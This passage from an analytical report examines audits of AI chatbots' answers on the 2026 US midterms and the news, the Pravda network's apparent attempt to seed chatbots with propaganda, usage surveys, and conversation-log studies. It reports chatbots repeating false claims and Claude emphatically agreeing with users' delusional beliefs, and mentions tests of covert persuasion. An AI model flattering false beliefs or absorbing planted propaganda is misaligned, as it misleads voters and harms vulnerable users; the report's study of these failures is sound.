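An audit's results also depend on how answers are graded. In an audit by the AI Democracy Projects (2024), experts rated 40% of answers to election questions as harmful, 39% as incomplete and 13% as biased. OpenAI's GPT-4 did better than the other models, but one in five of its answers was inaccurate. Although those models are now obsolete, the ratings still show why a single failure rate can mislead, since an accurate answer may fail to mention the identification a voter needs to bring.

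### Audits of the 2026 midterms

For a Washington Post investigation, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) asked six chatbots to write voter guides for addresses in every US county and analysed more than 3,000 of the results. In 48% of cases the chatbot didn't name the address's congressional district, and when it did name one, it was wrong 22% of the time. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, misreads the first figure as "a nearly 48-percent error rate" in AI-generated voter guides.

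Out of every 100 guides, about 48 named no district, 11 named the wrong one and 41 named the right one. A missing district is a serious gap in a voter guide, but voters can see that it is missing, whereas they may not notice that a district is wrong. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity were wrong least often, but only because they usually named no district. Claude and Amazon's Alexa+ were wrong for more than one address in five.

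The figure of 11 in 100 counts only district errors, so the share of guides with at least one error of any kind is probably higher. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri, which has none this year, and Claude listed two candidates for state offices in Wyoming as running for the US Senate.

Two other audits of chatbots' answers about the same election got quite different results. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Google's AI search answers on common questions about registration, dates, polling places and candidates. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the nonprofit's results from a report by the broadcaster NPR.

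| Audit | Questions | What counted as a failure | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| States United, January and February | Common voter questions in three states | A false statement | 0% |
| States United, same period | Who is running for governor (ChatGPT only) | An incomplete list | 88.9% |
| Innovating for the Public Good, October | Voting logistics | An outdated or inaccurate answer | 13.9% |
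| Innovating for the Public Good, October | Voting logistics | An error that could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| Schaul and Duncan, October | A guide for one address | No district named | 48% |
| Schaul and Duncan, October | A guide for one address | Wrong district, when the chatbot named one | 22% |

Before the 0% result, States United had found errors in 6.9% of Google's answers and 8.2% of ChatGPT's in a round in autumn 2025. During the second round, Google began responding to election questions with only a list of links, which contains no statement to mark as false. All 79 responses in one of the three test conditions took this form. ChatGPT kept writing full answers, so its improvement is more convincing, although the second round covered three states instead of six.

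The 88.9% comes largely from Arizona, where at least nine people had declared for governor and others could still file. Across both companies' written answers, the list of candidates for governor was incomplete every time for Arizona, 77.8% of the time for Michigan and 44.4% for Pennsylvania, so the result depended heavily on which states were audited.

The seven-chatbot study found that by October, ChatGPT was giving wrong or outdated information on one in ten voting questions, Copilot on one in four, and Claude on one in three. It also found that accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question, perhaps because its questions were fairly similar. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. The evidence is good enough to conclude that chatbots were unreliable on local details in 2026, but no single error rate describes them all.

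### Questions about the news

The largest audit of news answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC published in October 2025. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Significant sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading citations, were the most common and affected 31% of answers. Significant accuracy problems affected 20%.

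The accuracy figure is less than half the 45%, so the 45% shouldn't be read as how often chatbots get the news wrong. The graders worked for organisations that compete with chatbots for readers. This doesn't make them wrong, and they know the stories well, but it may have made them strict about how a chatbot credited its sources. The study tested free versions from spring 2025, so its rates shouldn't be applied to current models.

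Three audits from 2026 suggest that chatbots' failures have partly shifted from factual errors to poor judgement. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that get facts right but fail on context, in ways that can subtly legitimise conspiracy theories. These failures are harder to count because careful graders may disagree about how much context an answer needs.

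### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a Moscow-based group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. The sites have few human readers, and some researchers suspect that they are meant mainly to influence AI chatbots, a tactic critics call "LLM grooming". If enough pages repeat a claim, a chatbot may learn it in training or find it in a web search.

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims about 33% of the time. A later, smaller audit of four chatbots, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025, *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*), found that only 5% of answers repeated disinformation. About 8% referred to Pravda sites, and most of those answers warned that the source was unverified or disputed.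 The references clustered in "data voids", subjects with few reliable pages.

Both results can be right, because the two teams asked different questions. NewsGuard took 15 false claims that the network had spread and asked about each in three ways: neutrally, as if the claim were true, and as someone trying to produce propaganda might ask. The 33% is therefore a rate for questions about the network's own claims, including some asked in bad faith.

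For illustration, suppose a chatbot repeats a false claim in 33% of answers when the network dominates the search results and in 1% otherwise. If one question in eight is of the first kind, the overall rate is

> 0.125 × 33% + 0.875 × 1% ≈ 5%

The same chatbot would then produce roughly NewsGuard's result in one audit and Alyukov and colleagues' result in the other.

The teams also disagree about the cause. NewsGuard blames deliberate manipulation, while Alyukov and colleagues blame a shortage of reliable pages. Both can be true, since a propagandist can look for subjects with few reliable pages and publish on them. The evidence for a shortage is stronger, because chatbots also repeat false information when no propagandist is involved. When Schaul and Duncan asked ChatGPT about an address in Burke County, Georgia, it repeated a wrong district from a small website whose owner described himself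 as "just a guy with a laptop". If the shortage is the main problem, publishing good pages on neglected subjects should help more than trying to remove propaganda from training data.

A later NewsGuard audit has the same design as its first. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes two NewsGuard analysts, who based their questions on recent coverage by 12 partisan websites that pose as local news outlets. Seven chatbots cited such sites in 48.2% of 168 answers, and only one answer mentioned that the source was partisan. The missing warning is a fault, but this choice of questions makes the 48.2% much higher than it would be for ordinary political questions. An answer that cites a partisan site may still be accurate.

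### How many people ask

A growing minority of people get news from chatbots. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15% of US adults did so at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% a year earlier. It also reports that 65% never did, and only 1% preferred chatbots to other ways of getting news. In Britain, a survey by the media regulator Ofcom found that one in five people use AI to access news (Ponsford, 2026, *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*).

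Many more people see AI answers in search results, without going to a chatbot. Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, finds that 77% of US adults say they see these summaries at least sometimes.

Estimates of how many Americans use AI for election information vary widely. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of 5,273 adults were asking chatbots about the midterms in mid-October. Schaul and Duncan cite another survey in which two in five Americans had used AI to look up election information. As they describe it, that survey covered any election and any kind of AI, which could include search summaries, so 8% is the better figure for chatbots and the midterms.

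Among that 8% of adults, 76% looked up candidates' positions, 71% checked whether something they had heard elsewhere was accurate, and 40% wanted suggestions on how to decide their vote (Lee 2026, *AI 챗봇 선거 정보, 틀린 답보다 빠진 답이 문제다*). That last group is about 3% of all adults.

#### What the companies' records add

Companies can use chatbot conversations to measure what people ask, which people may misremember. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 American conversations with Claude. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) reports that the sample is from 21–27 September and that 0.01% is the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. In a sample of this size, 0.01% is 25 conversations.

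Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* (2026) used Anthropic data from April and May and put politics at about 0.5% of conversations, the same share as home furnishing. It defined politics much more narrowly than the analysis behind the 5.75% figure, so the two figures don't show a tenfold rise.

The figures of 3% of adults and 0.01% of conversations can also both be true, because the first counts people and the second counts conversations. If 100 people each have 300 conversations in a year, and three of them ask once for help with their vote, that is 3% of the people but only 3 in 30,000 conversations, or 0.01%. The real figures are less comparable than this, because Claude's users may differ from other people and "suggestions on how to decide" covers more than asking whom to vote for.

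Late September was also more than a month before the general election. Free Systems compared eight states that held primaries in May with 22 that voted later, and estimated that a primary raised the share of political conversations by about 20%. The general election had a much bigger effect. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5% of American conversations with Claude on Election Day were about elections or voting, ten times the September share.

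Even a small share of conversations can involve a lot of people. Of every 100 million conversations, 0.51% is 510,000 and 0.01% is 10,000. Spread over a national election, 10,000 requests for a recommendation would hardly matter, even if everyone followed the answer. But Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in judicial races and on ballot measures. Few reliable pages cover such contests, a few hundred votes can settle some of them, and voters are easier to persuade on ballot measures than in general elections. If chatbots are accidentally influencing election results, they are most likely doing so in these contests.

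The low shares are more reassuring about the hidden steering tested in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, because they mean a chatbot has few chances to steer users.

### Conversations that reinforce false beliefs

Conversation records can also show how chatbots respond to users' mistaken beliefs. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude for "disempowerment potential", which includes the risk that the user will come away with a distorted picture of reality. They found a severe risk of such distortion in roughly 1 conversation in 1,300. In some of these, Claude emphatically agreed with people who believed that others were persecuting them or that they had a special destiny.

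Users rated conversations with this potential more highly than other conversations, which fits the experiments on sycophancy. The share of such conversations also rose over time, but we can't tell from the records whether the chatbot changed or people began bringing it more personal problems.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, or about 560,000 of the 800 million weekly users it reported then. The rate is almost identical to Anthropic's 1 in 1,300, but this is a coincidence, since OpenAI counted users with possible symptoms and Anthropic counted conversations with a risky pattern.

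Neither figure shows that a chatbot caused anyone's belief. In any group of 800 million people, some will have delusions in a given week, whether or not they use chatbots. The World Health Organization estimates that schizophrenia alone affects roughly 1 person in 300, or about 0.3%. OpenAI's 0.07% is below that rate, but that doesn't show ChatGPT is harmless, because most people with schizophrenia don't show symptoms in their messages every week, and detection software will miss some who do.

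Conversation logs usually don't show what the user believed beforehand, whether they had stopped taking medication or what a friend had told them that morning. People who are becoming ill may talk to a chatbot more, which would produce a link between heavy use and delusions even if the chatbot had no effect. Sharma and colleagues' classifier rated the *potential* for distortion from the text, but it couldn't measure whether the user left the conversation more convinced.

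Logs are better evidence of influence when they show a chatbot introducing a strange idea that the user then takes up than when they show it agreeing with an idea the user already had. Even then, researchers would need to know how similar people fared without the chatbot. A company could find out by giving randomly chosen users a less agreeable version and following both groups for months. If it couldn't do that, it could compare users just before and after an update that changed how readily the chatbot agrees.

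### What people would have read instead

Most audits grade only the chatbot's answers, so they don't show whether its users end up worse informed. A chatbot that gives wrong answers 14% of the time leaves its users worse informed only if they would have been wrong less often without it.

An exception is a test by NPR and NewsGuard, described in Huo (2026), *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*. They put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods, and they repeated them uncritically less often than the search engines did. Chatbots had done badly on the same kind of question in the first Pravda audit,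 so this test is fairly strong evidence that chatbots with an alarming error rate can still do better than search engines.

The AI summaries above search results fared worse, and they have the largest audience. States United cites a study commissioned by the New York Times in which 37% to 56% of Google's summaries, depending on the model, made claims that their cited sources did not support. Such a claim may still be true, but a reader can't confirm it by following the link. *Google users are less likely to click on links* (Lieb, 2025) found that people who saw a summary clicked through to other sites less often, so few may try. The summary therefore partly replaces the pages below it, which hurts readers when those pages are good but helps them when the pages are propaganda.

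The British trials described earlier found that people researching prominent political issues learned about as much from a chatbot as from a web search. Nobody has run a similar trial on local elections, where a chatbot's effect depends on what each voter would have done without it. A guide that names the wrong district leaves a voter worse off if they would otherwise have opened the county's official sample ballot, but even a guide with mistakes may help someone who would have guessed in the judicial races. The 71% of election users who were checking a claim they had already heard might otherwise have believed it.
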